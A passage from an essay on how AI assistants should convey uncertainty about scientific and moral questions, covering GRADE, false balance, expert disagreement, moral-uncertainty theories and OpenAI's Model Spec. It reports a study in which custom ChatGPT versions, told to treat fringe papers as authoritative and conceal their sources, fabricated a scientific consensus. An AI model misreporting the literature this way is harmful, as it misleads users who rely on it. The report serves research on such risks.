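BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that two people can reasonably rate the same evidence differently. GRADE lets each of them see where the other lowered the rating. But GRADE doesn't rate agreement among experts, so reviewers could give the same "low" rating to a question on which every specialist is unsure and to one that has divided specialists for decades.

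### An answer about teenagers

GRADE suits the social media question because it shows how to weigh trials and surveys together. The assistant first has to choose an outcome, since "harm" could mean depression, lost sleep or poor marks. The studies in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant chooses symptoms of depression and finds forty surveys of teenagers and six randomised trials in which half the participants cut back on social media for a few weeks. Four of the trials found a slight improvement in mood among those who cut back, and two found no change.

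| Evidence | Starts at | Levels taken off | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six trials | High | One for bias, since participants knew whether they were cutting back and rated their own mood; one for indirectness, since most were university students | Low |
| Forty surveys | Low | One for bias, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online | Very low |

Another reviewer might lower the trials' rating by a further level because two of them found no effect, but we assume here that the differences between the trials' results are small enough to be chance. A reviewer might also raise the surveys' rating if mood gets steadily worse as hours online go up. That pattern is little reason to raise it, though, because it would also appear if the unhappiest teenagers went online most.

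The assistant could then reply:

> "Social media probably makes people a little unhappier on average, but the evidence is weak. In four out of six trials, people who cut back for a few weeks felt slightly better. Most of them were university students, though, and knowing they'd cut back may have affected how they rated their mood. In surveys, teenagers who use social media heavily are a bit unhappier, but unhappy teenagers may go online more. Researchers who've read all this still disagree about whether social media is to blame. You also can't learn much from the average about a child who's being bullied online or is up until two. Are you asking about someone in particular?"

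The sentence about researchers comes from outside GRADE, and the assistant should include it only if it has found such a disagreement. The remark about averages follows another IPCC rule: if an effect could go either way, authors should describe the conditions or evidence for each direction.

The reply gives no probability. If a user asked for one, the assistant would first have to specify which claim it applied to. The assistant might assign 70% to "at least a small average effect on mood" but 3% to "a large effect on most teenagers", and a user could read "70% that it's harmful" as either claim.

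### False balance and false certainty

An assistant can misrepresent a dispute through false balance or false certainty. False balance is presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one, as in "some scientists think vaccines cause autism and others don't". False certainty is presenting an open question as settled. If developers can adjust only how much a model hedges, reducing one error will increase the other. A model that learns to add "scientists disagree" to answers on controversial topics will add it to answers about vaccines, while training a model to state the consensus firmly will make it sound too certain when the consensus is weak.

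To reduce both errors, the model has to judge individual claims instead of topics. On climate change, for example, it is settled that human activity has caused most of the warming since 1950, but predictions of how much rain a particular valley will get in 2060 are not settled. An assistant can state the first as fact and explain its doubts about the second in the same reply.

Cautious wording can mislead even when each instance is defensible. In the IPCC's Fifth Assessment, findings about the physical climate carried only medium confidence on average. Someone who skimmed the qualifiers could conclude that scientists are only moderately sure about climate change as a whole.

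"There's no evidence that it's harmful" can mislead because people say it both about products that researchers have tested thoroughly and about those nobody has tested. An assistant should say which it means, with a sentence such as "Three large studies looked for harm and didn't find any" or "Nobody has studied whether it's harmful."

An assistant should express doubt about a settled claim only when it can name some evidence for the doubt. Experts have sometimes been wrong about matters they thought settled, but a general reminder of this applies equally to every claim, so it doesn't help the user assess any particular one.

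### Who counts as an expert

An assistant that reports what experts think needs a way to identify those experts. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientists learn what to ignore through years of face-to-face contact with colleagues, which a language model doesn't have. One example is viXra, a website for papers with alternative views of science. viXra's authors are usually qualified scientists who can write in the standard style, so neither a doctorate nor a professional-looking paper is enough to show that specialists take a claim seriously.

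An assistant can look for other signs, such as whether specialists have tested the claim and whether anyone has reproduced the result. It should also check that a person's expertise covers the question, because a distinguished physicist may know little about vaccines. These signs are imperfect and will most disadvantage good ideas that are new.

An assistant's definition of an expert can also be circular. If it counts people as experts on vaccines only when they accept the consensus, it will find that all experts accept it. It should define the group regardless of their conclusions, for example as everyone who has published data on teenagers and social media in the past five years. It should then tell the user which group it means, since psychiatrists who treat distressed teenagers and researchers who survey whole schools may disagree partly because they see different teenagers.

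### Conciliate or stand firm

Philosophers have long argued about what someone should do on learning that an "epistemic peer", an equally capable and well-informed person, disagrees with them. In David Christensen's well-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, $43 and $45. Conciliationists such as Christensen hold that both should become much less sure of their answers.

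Those who favour standing firm, as Thomas Kelly has in some of his work, reply that it matters who reasoned correctly. If one friend did the sum properly, the other's mistake doesn't weaken the support for the right answer. But both friends think they did the sum properly. Conciliation is awkward too, since philosophers disagree about it and anyone who accepts it therefore seems obliged to become less sure of it.

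A conciliating assistant would move its own estimate towards the experts'. Averaging isn't enough, because the right estimate also depends on whether the experts share evidence. Suppose an assistant starts at 50% on some claim, and three experts each reach 70% from the same starting point. If they all relied on the same study, 70% is about right. If each had independent evidence, each one multiplies the odds by 7/3, so the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. The assistant therefore has to find out whether the experts reached their views separately before treating their agreement as strong evidence. The IPCC tries to protect this independence by suggesting that authors write down their own assessments before discussing them.

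An assistant that stood firm would report its own reading of the evidence even when most specialists disagreed. That is risky if the user can't check the reasoning, because a model can be just as fluent when it is wrong. The risk is much lower when the assistant has found something checkable, such as an arithmetic mistake in a famous paper. Keeping quiet about it out of deference would be bad for everyone, including the specialists.

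It is probably best to report expert opinion first and then any disagreement with it, for example, "Most researchers in this field think the effect is real. I'm less sure, because the two largest trials measured different things." The user then learns both views and who holds each one.

Neither position gives an assistant a reason to back down when a user merely expresses doubt, because "I don't buy it" is very little evidence about the climate. If the user links to a new study, that is some evidence, and the assistant should read it.

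### What models do under doubt

*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether models retreat into false balance when users are sceptical. Cheon put questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution to three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some questions were about established findings, and others presented a common myth as the user's own opinion. Cheon varied how doubtful the user sounded, from neutral to worried to strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 replies.

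None of the models moved towards false balance. On climate, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen's language became moderately more assertive but softer in tone, and Mistral's hardly changed. To check that Llama's difference was more than stylistic, Cheon had another model compare pairs of replies. It rated the reply to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

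Mistral's steadiness may not show that it can resist a user's doubt. Cheon trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen but only 72% of the time for Mistral, which suggests that Mistral's internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt.

The good result also didn't hold everywhere. When the user was sceptical, Llama rebutted climate myths more assertively but vaccine myths slightly less assertively. In conversations where the user's scepticism grew over five turns, Llama corrected climate myths more firmly but stated climate facts less firmly, and Qwen became less assertive overall. These longer conversations covered only a modest number of questions, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

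The main measure counted certain kinds of phrase, which is crude because a reply can imply that two sides are equal without using any of them. The models are also far smaller than the ones most people use. More fundamentally, the main analysis covered only settled science, so a model that treated every scientific claim as settled would have done very well. A fuller test would pair each settled claim with an open one, have the user express the same doubt about both, and give the model credit only for telling them apart.

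Collins and colleagues studied a different danger, that someone might set up an assistant to misreport science. They made two custom versions of ChatGPT, running GPT-5.1, and gave each ten viXra papers on a topic in physics. They told both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that would lead back to viXra. Two physicists on the team then marked the answers to 11 questions, each out of ten. Ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10, while the custom versions scored at or near zero.

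One question was whether a deeper law of physics explains the fine-structure constant, the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism. The physicists' answer was "we don't know yet". The altered version's answer was that one does, and that authors "across the literature" agree. It then listed ten different explanations, so it had counted people who each think the others have the wrong law as a consensus that such a law exists.

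The two physicists also disagreed about the ordinary version's reply to that question, which was that nobody has explained the constant yet but that it probably follows from a deeper theory. One gave it 6 and the other gave it 10, while their marks for ChatGPT's other answers never differed by more than 2. Even specialists may disagree about how good an "I don't know" is.

Collins and colleagues call their work a demonstration, which is fair. The altered versions followed their instructions, so the results don't show that assistants drift towards fringe science by themselves. The physicists who marked the answers had also chosen the papers and the questions, and nobody tested whether the public would believe the replies. But the method needed no programming and only a few days' work, so an assistant's description of "the literature" is only as reliable as the material its operator has given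 it.

### Training without a settled answer

Developers can check whether a model recognises the state of the evidence about social media, even though they can't mark its answer right or wrong. AVeriTeC, a collection of claims for fact-checking, uses four labels: supported, refuted, not enough evidence, and conflicting evidence. The last two correspond to the first two rows of the table at the start of this section.

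Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More*, used AVeriTeC to test a method called aspect-based causal abstention, which tries to tell those two apart:

1. One copy of the model suggests angles from which to consider a question. For the claim that vitamin D helps protect against COVID-19, these included peer-reviewed studies and health guidelines. A second copy rejects unsuitable angles, and the two agree on how much weight each should have.
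2. The model reasons and answers several times from each angle, and a formula estimates how far to trust the answers from that angle.
3. A program turns the best answer from each angle into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how far these answers spread out from their weighted average.
4. If the spread is wide, the model says that the evidence conflicts. If the average is close to phrases like "I don't know", it says that it doesn't know enough. Otherwise it combines the answers.

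With GPT-4.1, the method recognised 38.5% of the AVeriTeC claims that called for abstention, compared with 27.6% when the model simply answered. Among the claims it recognised, it mislabelled 14.3% of those with conflicting evidence as having insufficient evidence, and 18.7% of those with insufficient evidence as having conflicting evidence. It therefore gave the right reason for about 32% of all the claims that called for abstention.

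The method's labels are also slightly misleading. It detects disagreement among a model's own answers, which may come from a dispute between studies or from gaps in the model's knowledge. In the paper's opening example, models identify the bell ringer of Notre Dame as Quasimodo, and the method detects a conflict between fiction and history. The question is underspecified, but the evidence doesn't conflict, so the assistant should ask whether the user means the novel.

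The labels can be wrong too. One test question is whether the world really began with a Big Bang, and its recorded answer is that nobody can say. But the evidence that the universe expanded from a hot, dense state is overwhelming, and only what came before that state is an open question. A model trained on this label would learn to treat well-supported claims as unsettled.

Developers can also draw training targets from surveys of experts. If 70% of specialists accept a claim, a developer can use 0.7 as a soft label, a training target that records how people's judgements divide. This label measures opinion among the specialists who replied, not the probability that the claim is true. Suppose a hundred specialists are each 60% sure of a claim. If asked to vote yes or no, all would vote yes, and the soft label would be 1. A model trained on that label would learn to assign the claim a probability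 of 1, though each specialist is only 60% sure. Such labels can teach a model to report what share of specialists accept a claim. To teach it how confident to be, the developer should ask the specialists for probabilities.

Systematic reviews may be the best target for teaching a model to weigh evidence. A developer could give the model the studies behind a review, without the review's conclusions, and compare its rating of the evidence for each outcome with the reviewers'. The reviewers' ratings are one team's judgement, by one method, of the studies available when they searched. Since careful reviewers differ, a rating one level away should get partial credit. The reasons should count for more than the level, because a model that outputs "low, because the trials were tiny" when the trials were large has learned to guess the label.

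A developer can also use disputes that have since been settled. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected a bacterium, which turned out to cause many of them. The developer could give a model only what doctors had published by 1985, ask for the probability that bacteria cause ulcers, and compute a Brier score. This is the only one of these targets that rewards being right about the world. But the model almost certainly learned the outcome in training, and withholding later documents won't undo that. The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before the dispute was settled, which is expensive and leaves much less training data.

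Choosing which disputes to include is another problem, because people are more likely to remember those in which the majority view was overturned. Suppose the majority view survives in nine disputes out of ten, but a developer collects twenty famous cases in which it survived only ten times. A model trained on these would learn to give the majority view a 50% chance, and would give far too much credence to fringe claims like those on viXra. The developer should instead take every open question from, say, a set of 1980 textbooks. Some of those will still be open, and leaving them out would bias the set towards questions that were easy to settle.

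### A US requirement to acknowledge uncertainty

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which makes some of this a matter of contract for language models that federal agencies buy. Under its "truth-seeking" principle, these models "shall acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The order places no duty on assistants that companies sell to the public.

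In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memo telling agencies how to carry out the order. New contracts for language models must include the principle, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies may also ask a vendor how its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives, tells the model to respond when information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. The memo lapses after two years unless OMB's director extends it.

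The requirement was still in force in autumn 2026, in a somewhat softer form. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, issued a contract clause effective 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause keeps the wording about uncertainty but asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make their models respond factually, and mostly drops the term "unbiased AI principles". Civil-society groups including EPIC (2026) had objected in August that the principles were ill-defined. By contrast, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies model contract language.

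"Incomplete or contradictory" reasonably describes both little evidence and conflicting evidence. But an assistant could meet the requirement by saying "experts disagree" in either case, and the sentence doesn't also require it to avoid doubt where the evidence is clear. The order also doesn't define "reliable". Someone who thinks viXra is reliable would find the information about gravitational waves contradictory, and could ask a vendor to make its model's answers reflect that.

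## Moral questions: what not knowing could mean

A user can imagine studies that would settle whether social media harms teenagers, but it is much harder to say what would settle whether eating meat is wrong. An assistant that says "I don't know whether eating meat is wrong" could mean at least five things.

| What the reply could mean | View behind it | Would a percentage make sense? |
|---|---|---|
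| There is a right answer and I haven't found it | Realism | Yes |
| My attitude to it is unsettled | Expressivism | Philosophers disagree |
| The answer depends on whose standards you use | Relativism | Only for what one set of standards implies |
| Nobody can rank the values on each side | Incomparability | No |
| I'd rather not influence you | None in particular | No |

### Five readings of one sentence

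Moral realists think that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. *A Critique of Harman's Empiric Relativism* (1993) defends one such view, that the moral character of an action doesn't depend on how individuals or groups think or feel about it. On this view, an assistant that doesn't know whether eating meat is wrong is missing a fact, as it would be if it didn't know someone's birthday, but it can't look this fact up.

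Expressivists think that moral judgements are closer to desires than to beliefs. To call eating meat wrong is, roughly, to express disapproval of it. On this reading, "I don't know" describes someone whose attitude hasn't settled, perhaps because a film about slaughterhouses horrified them but they still enjoy eating bacon. This reading is awkward to apply to an assistant, because we don't know whether a language model approves or disapproves of anything. But users do have such attitudes, and an assistant can help them work out what they think.

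For relativists, a moral judgement is true or justified only relative to some group's standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) gives the example of "Polygamy is morally wrong", which to a relativist may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. Gilbert Harman, a prominent relativist, argued that claims about what a person ought to do hold only among people who have implicitly agreed on how to behave. "Is eating meat wrong?" would then be missing a detail, like a question about a central bank that leaves out which one. But the user can't always supply the detail, because in the more common version of relativism the relevant standards are those of whoever makes the judgement. An assistant would have to decide whose standards it was using and tell the user.

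Sometimes people know everything relevant and still can't rank their options. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, gives the example of choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving when neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make accounting the better choice, but many people would still find neither better. Someone might be similarly torn between sparing a lamb and eating the Sunday lunch their grandmother has cooked for forty years, and a slightly tastier lunch wouldn't settle the choice.

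This test shows that the options aren't equal, but it doesn't rule out ignorance, because improving the gravy doesn't help anyone work out what a lamb's life is worth. Chang (2005) maintains in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* that some hard cases involve neither ignorance nor vagueness. In these cases the options are "on a par", a fourth way of comparing besides better, worse and equally good, and roughly speaking, a person can rationally choose either. Joseph Raz thought such options were incomparable, and Boot agrees with him. Chang thinks the difference matters because there may be no justified choice between incomparable options. If the lamb and the lunch are on a par, an assistant has a definite answer, which is that either choice is reasonable.

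An assistant that says "I don't know" to avoid influencing the user may know exactly what it would say. A developer who wants this reticence in moral arguments needs a reason other than relativism. Developers sometimes argue that if no moral standards are uniquely right, it is best to leave other people's alone. But that is itself a claim about how to behave, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers deny that relativism implies it.

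### What a percentage could measure

If moral realism is true, "There's a 30% chance that eating meat is wrong" expresses a degree of belief in the ordinary way, though nobody can check it against an outcome. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) suggests an indirect check: someone who was 99% confident in a moral theory and abandoned it a year later was probably overconfident.

For a relativist, the 30% could be the chance that a particular community's standards, properly applied, forbid eating meat. If two options are incomparable or on a par, giving each a 50% chance of being better would be a mistake, because someone can be certain that neither is better.

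Expressivists have more trouble explaining moral uncertainty. Someone can be nearly certain that white lies are slightly wrong, yet doubt that eating meat is wrong while thinking that, if it is, it is terribly wrong. A belief can capture both how sure someone is and how serious they think the wrong is, because its strength is separate from its content. A desire seems to have only its strength, so if the strength of your disapproval shows how wrong you think eating meat is, nothing is left to show how sure you are. *Quasi-realism and normative certitude* (Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson, 2020) traces this challenge to a 2002 paper by Michael Smith.

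James Lenman answered that wondering whether eating meat is wrong means wondering whether an improved version of yourself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed, would disapprove of it. You can put a percentage on that, but as MacAskill and colleagues point out, the percentage measures uncertainty about psychology. You could be sure that your improved self would disapprove and still wonder whether that self would be right.

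Michael Ridge tried to fix this by adding a second factor, the strength of your desire to do what such an adviser would approve of, relative to your other desires. But then falling in love would make you less sure of your moral views, only because some of your other desires had grown stronger. Andrew Sepielli separated how strongly you favour blaming people for something from how much blame you favour. Someone who doubts that eating meat is a grave wrong would weakly favour blaming people heavily for it. This separates certainty from seriousness, but depression can weaken a person's support for praising charity work without making them less sure that it is right.

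MacAskill and colleagues accept that a better account may turn up. Other expressivists reply that being sure of something consists in how one would bet, for moral and factual claims alike, so moral attitudes need no extra structure.

Even before philosophers settle this, an assistant should separate how confident it is that an act is wrong from how serious the wrong would be. "I doubt that eating meat is wrong, but if it is, it's very wrong" is much more useful than "30%" to someone deciding what to eat.

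### Deciding what to eat anyway

Suppose a user gives a credence of 0.3 to a moral view that scores eating meat at −100, because of what it does to animals. The other 0.7 goes to a view that scores it at +5, because animals don't count and meat is enjoyable. A vegetarian meal scores 0 on both. MacAskill and colleagues call such scores "choiceworthiness", meaning the strength of the reasons for an option. The expected choiceworthiness of eating meat is

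0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 5 = −30 + 3.5 = −26.5

This is below 0, so a user who maximises expected choiceworthiness should have the vegetarian meal. A user who follows "My Favourite Theory", the rule of acting on the more probable view, may eat the meat. With these scores, the credence in the first view would have to fall below 1 in 21, or about 5%, for the two rules to agree.

The argument for counting the scores is that people already do so with ordinary risks. A driver who thinks there is probably nobody round a blind corner should still slow down, because hitting someone would be much worse than being late.

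My Favourite Theory also depends on how people count theories. Suppose the user learns that the view permitting meat comes in three slightly different versions and gives each a credence of about 0.23. The view that forbids meat, at 0.3, is now the favourite, so the user has to give up meat because of a distinction that has nothing to do with it. A variant called "My Favourite Option" avoids this by choosing the option most likely to be permissible, which is still eating meat, at 0.7. But it too doesn't account for how much is at stake.

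The best choice may even be wrong on every view. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor who is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. One of her options is fine if it matters and extremely wrong if it doesn't, a second is the reverse, and a third is slightly wrong either way. She should take the third, even though she is certain it is wrong.

One drawback of counting the scores is that an improbable theory can determine the answer if its scores are extreme enough. Suppose the user gives a credence of one in a thousand to the view that killing an insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person. Growing crops kills a great many insects, so this view could determine what the user should eat at every meal. MacAskill and colleagues reply that tiny chances of enormous outcomes cause the same trouble in decisions about ordinary facts, so a solution for those decisions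 would probably work for moral ones too. That is fair, but they admit that nobody has a wholly satisfactory solution.

They also warn against concluding from a case like the one above that everyone should be vegetarian. Buying beef leads farmers to raise more cattle. If those cattle have good lives, and adding good lives to the world is good, not buying the beef may be the wrong choice. The time and money that a strict diet takes could also go to charity. On their 2016 figures, an extra $1.53 a week for forty years would save a life in a poor country. They still think the argument is basically right for factory-farmed chicken, because the birds' lives are so bad.

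### Where the scores come from

It isn't obvious what justifies putting the scores of −100 and +5 on the same scale. Suppose ordinary morality gives a human's welfare 10,000 times the weight of an animal's, and a rival view gives them equal weight. MacAskill and colleagues point out two natural ways to get from the first view to the second. We could raise the value of animals to match that of humans, which makes eating meat a very grave wrong, or lower the value of humans to match that of animals, which makes eating meat no worse than ordinary morality says it is.

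In the worked case, a similar change could turn −100 into −1. Eating meat would still be wrong on the first view, but the expected choiceworthiness would become 0.3 × (−1) + 0.7 × 5 = 3.2, so the user should eat it. The answer changes at a score of about −11.7, and neither view determines whether the correct score is above or below that.

Two views that agree about everything except whether animals count are easier to compare, because it is natural to assume that they give human welfare the same value. Where views lack such common ground, MacAskill and colleagues would rescale the theories so that their scores have the same spread, which gives each theory equal weight apart from the user's credence in it. If the user did this for only the two meals in the worked case, the more probable view would determine the answer, and the meat would be permissible. So the answer depends on whether the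 −100 reflects a real comparison between the views or only an arbitrary choice of units.

In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the user's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, which avoids comparing scores across theories. In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She likes the pie best and the curry least.

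| Kira's moral views | Credence | What they permit |
|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40% | Pork pie |
| Pigs count but clams don't | 30% | Linguine |
| All animals count | 10% | Curry |
| Eating pork is forbidden | 20% | Linguine or curry |

Under My Favourite Theory, the choice is the pie. Under My Favourite Option, it is the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate objects to it strongly, and that maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably lead to the same choice.

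The imaginary delegates bargain because they believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote. Even a large majority then has a reason to make concessions to a small minority. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

Majority votes in a parliament can form a cycle. With three theories of equal weight, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The result can also depend on whether the delegates vote on one dinner or on a lifetime of dinners, and Newberry and Ord don't claim to have found the ideal voting rules. If an assistant used this method, a user couldn't check what the imaginary delegates would have agreed to. The idea is more useful for suggesting compromises, such as giving up factory-farmed chicken but keeping Grandmother's lamb.

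### Why a survey result isn't a credence

All these methods start from credences, which opinion polls don't provide. If 30% of people in a country say that eating meat is wrong, it doesn't follow that there is a 30% chance they are right.

If the figure in a neighboring country were 60%, an assistant that used polls this way would become twice as sure that eating meat is wrong whenever its user crossed the border. In a society where most people polled accepted slavery, it would have concluded that slavery was probably not wrong. Like a vote among specialists, a poll also leaves out how sure people are.

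The people in a poll may not have reached their views independently, either. Most people who approve of eating meat grew up eating it and would have to give up something they enjoy if they changed their minds. MacAskill and colleagues list upbringing, self-interest and the influence of peers among the common sources of moral bias.

The poll is more useful to a relativist, because it helps to show what a society's standards are. But even on that view, if the majority's convictions set the standard and 70% of people think eating meat is permissible, the claim that it is permissible is true for that society, not 70% likely to be true.

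Disagreement is still a reason for doubt, as it is on factual questions, but how far an assistant should adjust its view depends on who disagrees and why. We learn more from someone who gave up meat after long thought, or from a lifelong vegetarian who concluded that eating meat was fine, than from someone who has never considered the question. A poll is worth reporting if the assistant makes clear that it is a poll, for example by saying, "About 30% of people here think it's wrong."

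### Five ways to answer

An assistant could respond to the question about meat in any of these ways:

| Form of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| A verdict with reasons | "I think buying factory-farmed meat is wrong, because it causes a lot of suffering for a small pleasure." |
| A map of positions | "Some people object to the suffering and some to the killing. Others think animals count for little or nothing." |
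| A conditional verdict | "If a chicken's pain matters even a tenth as much as a dog's, cheap chicken is very hard to justify." |
| Help with the user's reasoning | "Would it still bother you if the animal had lived well and died painlessly?" |
| Silence | "I'd rather not take a side on this." |

A verdict with reasons shows where the assistant stands and gives the user something to argue with, which many people want from a conversation about ethics. But unlike a friend offering an opinion, one assistant talks to millions of people. If it gives them all the same verdict, and argues more fluently than they can, it could shift a whole society's opinion on a question that thoughtful people find hard.

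A map of positions suits a student, or anyone who has met only one side. It is less likely to push users towards a conclusion, but it can create false balance and leave a user who wanted help with a decision no closer to making one. A good map shows what each position depends on and which objections its defenders find hardest to answer.

Conditional verdicts let an assistant commit to its reasoning while leaving the moral premise to the user. Other people can check whether the conclusion follows, even if they disagree about the premise. But the premise has to be something the user can assess. "If animals have full moral status, eating them is wrong" hardly helps, because anyone who could judge the first half would already know the second. Comparing a chicken's pain with a dog's is better, since most people have some idea of how much a dog's pain matters to them. The assistant can still steer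 users by choosing which conditions to mention, so it should include at least one that leads the other way, such as the possibility that well-kept cattle benefit from being alive.

Helping users with their own reasoning treats the decision as theirs, and it works on almost any view of what morality is. It suits Lenman's account especially well, because information and reflection would bring users closer to their improved selves. But it is slow, and irritating for someone who asked a direct question. Leading questions can influence people as much as a verdict does, but less openly. This approach may also help users find an excuse if they are looking for one.

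Silence protects users from influence and the developer from complaints. It is honest only if the assistant says it is choosing not to answer. But it leaves users without arguments they could easily find in a library. Someone also has to decide which questions are too controversial to answer, and that decision is itself a moral judgment.

For the question about meat, a conditional verdict followed by a question is probably the best place to start:

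> "A lot depends on how much you think animals matter. If a chicken's pain matters even a tenth as much as a dog's, I think cheap chicken is very hard to justify, because the birds live so badly and you could eat something else. I'm less sure about lamb from a good farm. If it's fine to kill an animal that has had a good life, buying the lamb may be fine too. Is it the suffering that bothers you, or the killing?"

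If the user then asks what the assistant itself thinks, it can say which way it leans and how firmly, though developers disagree about whether it should.

### Plain verdicts on clear wrongs

If a user asks whether it is wrong to torture a child for fun, the assistant should say yes without hedging, and give a reason if the user wants one. "It depends on your values" would be a bad answer because it suggests that some reasonable set of values would allow the torture.

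An assistant can say that torturing a child is wrong without knowing which moral theory is right. Theories that disagree about eating meat agree on this, some because of the child's suffering and others because of the child's rights. Doubt about the nature of morality doesn't weaken the verdict much either. An expressivist can disapprove of torture without reservation, and a relativist can condemn it by the standards that the assistant and nearly all its users share. MacAskill and colleagues want people to be less sure of most of their moral views, but they think high confidence is reasonable where agreement is widespread, as it is that killing an innocent adult is wrong, other things being equal.

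The strongest objection is that people have agreed on terrible things. Many societies accepted slavery for centuries, and an assistant trained on their writings might have called it plainly permissible. But that agreement excluded the enslaved and served the interests of those who agreed. Before treating a verdict as clear, a developer should ask whether the people it disadvantages had a say, and whether different moral theories support it on different grounds.

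A developer could also count its own opinions as clear moral answers. Many people think abortion is clearly wrong and many others think it is clearly permissible, so feeling that an answer is obvious isn't enough. The assistant should treat a question as open if informed people who have thought about it as long as anyone still reject the verdict, as they do with abortion and eating meat. It should also give a plain verdict only on the part of a question that is clear. It can say that stealing from a neighbour for fun is wrong, but whether a parent may steal medicine for a sick child needs a longer answer.

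## Moral questions: training and grading answers

To train an assistant to answer questions like "Is eating meat wrong?", a developer has to score its replies, but there is no answer key. The developer can instead score them against a written rule about how to answer, a record of how people's judgements divide, or a rubric listing the features a good answer should have. Each gives the developer a number to train on, but the choice among them determines whose judgement that number reflects.

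| Target | What earns a high score | Whose judgement it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Following the rule | Whoever wrote the rule |
| Spread of judgements | Dividing answers as people did | The people who answered, and whoever chose them |
| Rubric | Having the listed features | Whoever wrote the list and set the points |

### A written rule

One public example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long document about how the company wants its models to behave. A developer can train a model on a document like this by collecting prompts that a rule covers, having people or another model judge which replies comply, and rewarding those replies. The Spec includes sample replies marked as compliant or as violations, which help the judges. OpenAI has also released prompts it used to test its models against an earlier version.

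The details here come from the 27 October 2025 version of the Spec, which OpenAI revised on 18 August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list clearer guidance on false premises and a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but no change to the rules on moral questions.

Under those rules, an assistant should treat moral questions in one of three ways:

- On most of them, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance.
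- On fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, it should clearly state that they are wrong.
- Where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing view, it should answer plainly. One example is whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and the compliant answer is "Yes".

People can usually agree on whether a reply takes a stance, so replies are easy to grade under the first rule. Deciding which rule applies is harder. Many opponents of abortion think it violates a fundamental right to life, and many supporters think a ban violates a woman's right to control her own body. Both groups could say that abortion belongs under the second rule but want opposite verdicts, so someone at OpenAI has to decide between them.

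OpenAI defends neutrality by saying that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". That is a serious reason when one assistant talks to so many people. But the company also wants the assistant to give each view attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. Evidence rarely settles a moral question, so acceptance will often decide how much space a view gets. When most people accepted slavery, this rule would have favoured its defenders, and OpenAI could write an exception only because most people have since changed their minds.

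The Spec has no obvious place for moral uncertainty. It lists five causes of uncertainty: limited knowledge or reasoning, outdated information, unclear requests, limits in the world (such as private information or what would have happened in a different past), and predictions. None of them is doubt about what is right. When a user asks for an opinion, the assistant should present its reply as "inherently subjective rather than expressing uncertainty". So it can describe other people's views on eating meat or offer a subjective take, but the Spec doesn't provide for a reply like "I've weighed the arguments and I'm not sure whether it's wrong." Calling every moral opinion subjective also comes close to taking a side on whether moral questions have right answers.

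OpenAI does allow uncertainty about at least one other question without an answer key. When a user asks whether the assistant is conscious, the compliant reply is that it is "quite uncertain", because there is no agreed definition of consciousness or reliable test for it. An assistant could answer the question about meat similarly, by saying that it is unsure and what it is unsure about.

Some of the sample replies are less honest than they could be. The assistant may reply that it has no opinions on affirmative action when asked whether it believes in it. But a rule against taking a stance can only stop an assistant from expressing opinions, not from having them. "I don't take sides on this" would be accurate whether or not the model leans one way. In another example, the assistant says it is flipping an imaginary coin when a user insists that it pick a side in a debate. That is more candid,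 since nobody would mistake the result for a considered judgement.

OpenAI's general advice on uncertainty is mixed. It tells the assistant to mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. That is a good test, and it would cover someone deciding what to eat. But OpenAI also ranks outcomes from a confident right answer down to a confident wrong one, which makes sense only if there is an answer key. It also tells the assistant not to give percentages unless asked. A forecast of "about 30%" would then become something like "it might", and the user may not know that a number was available.

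A written rule mostly reflects the judgement of the company that wrote it, although OpenAI says that several changes in September 2025 drew on public input. Users and developers can also override the neutrality rule. In one sample, an assistant argues against affirmative action because a developer told it to, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person reading the reply may not know about the instruction.

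### The spread of people's judgements

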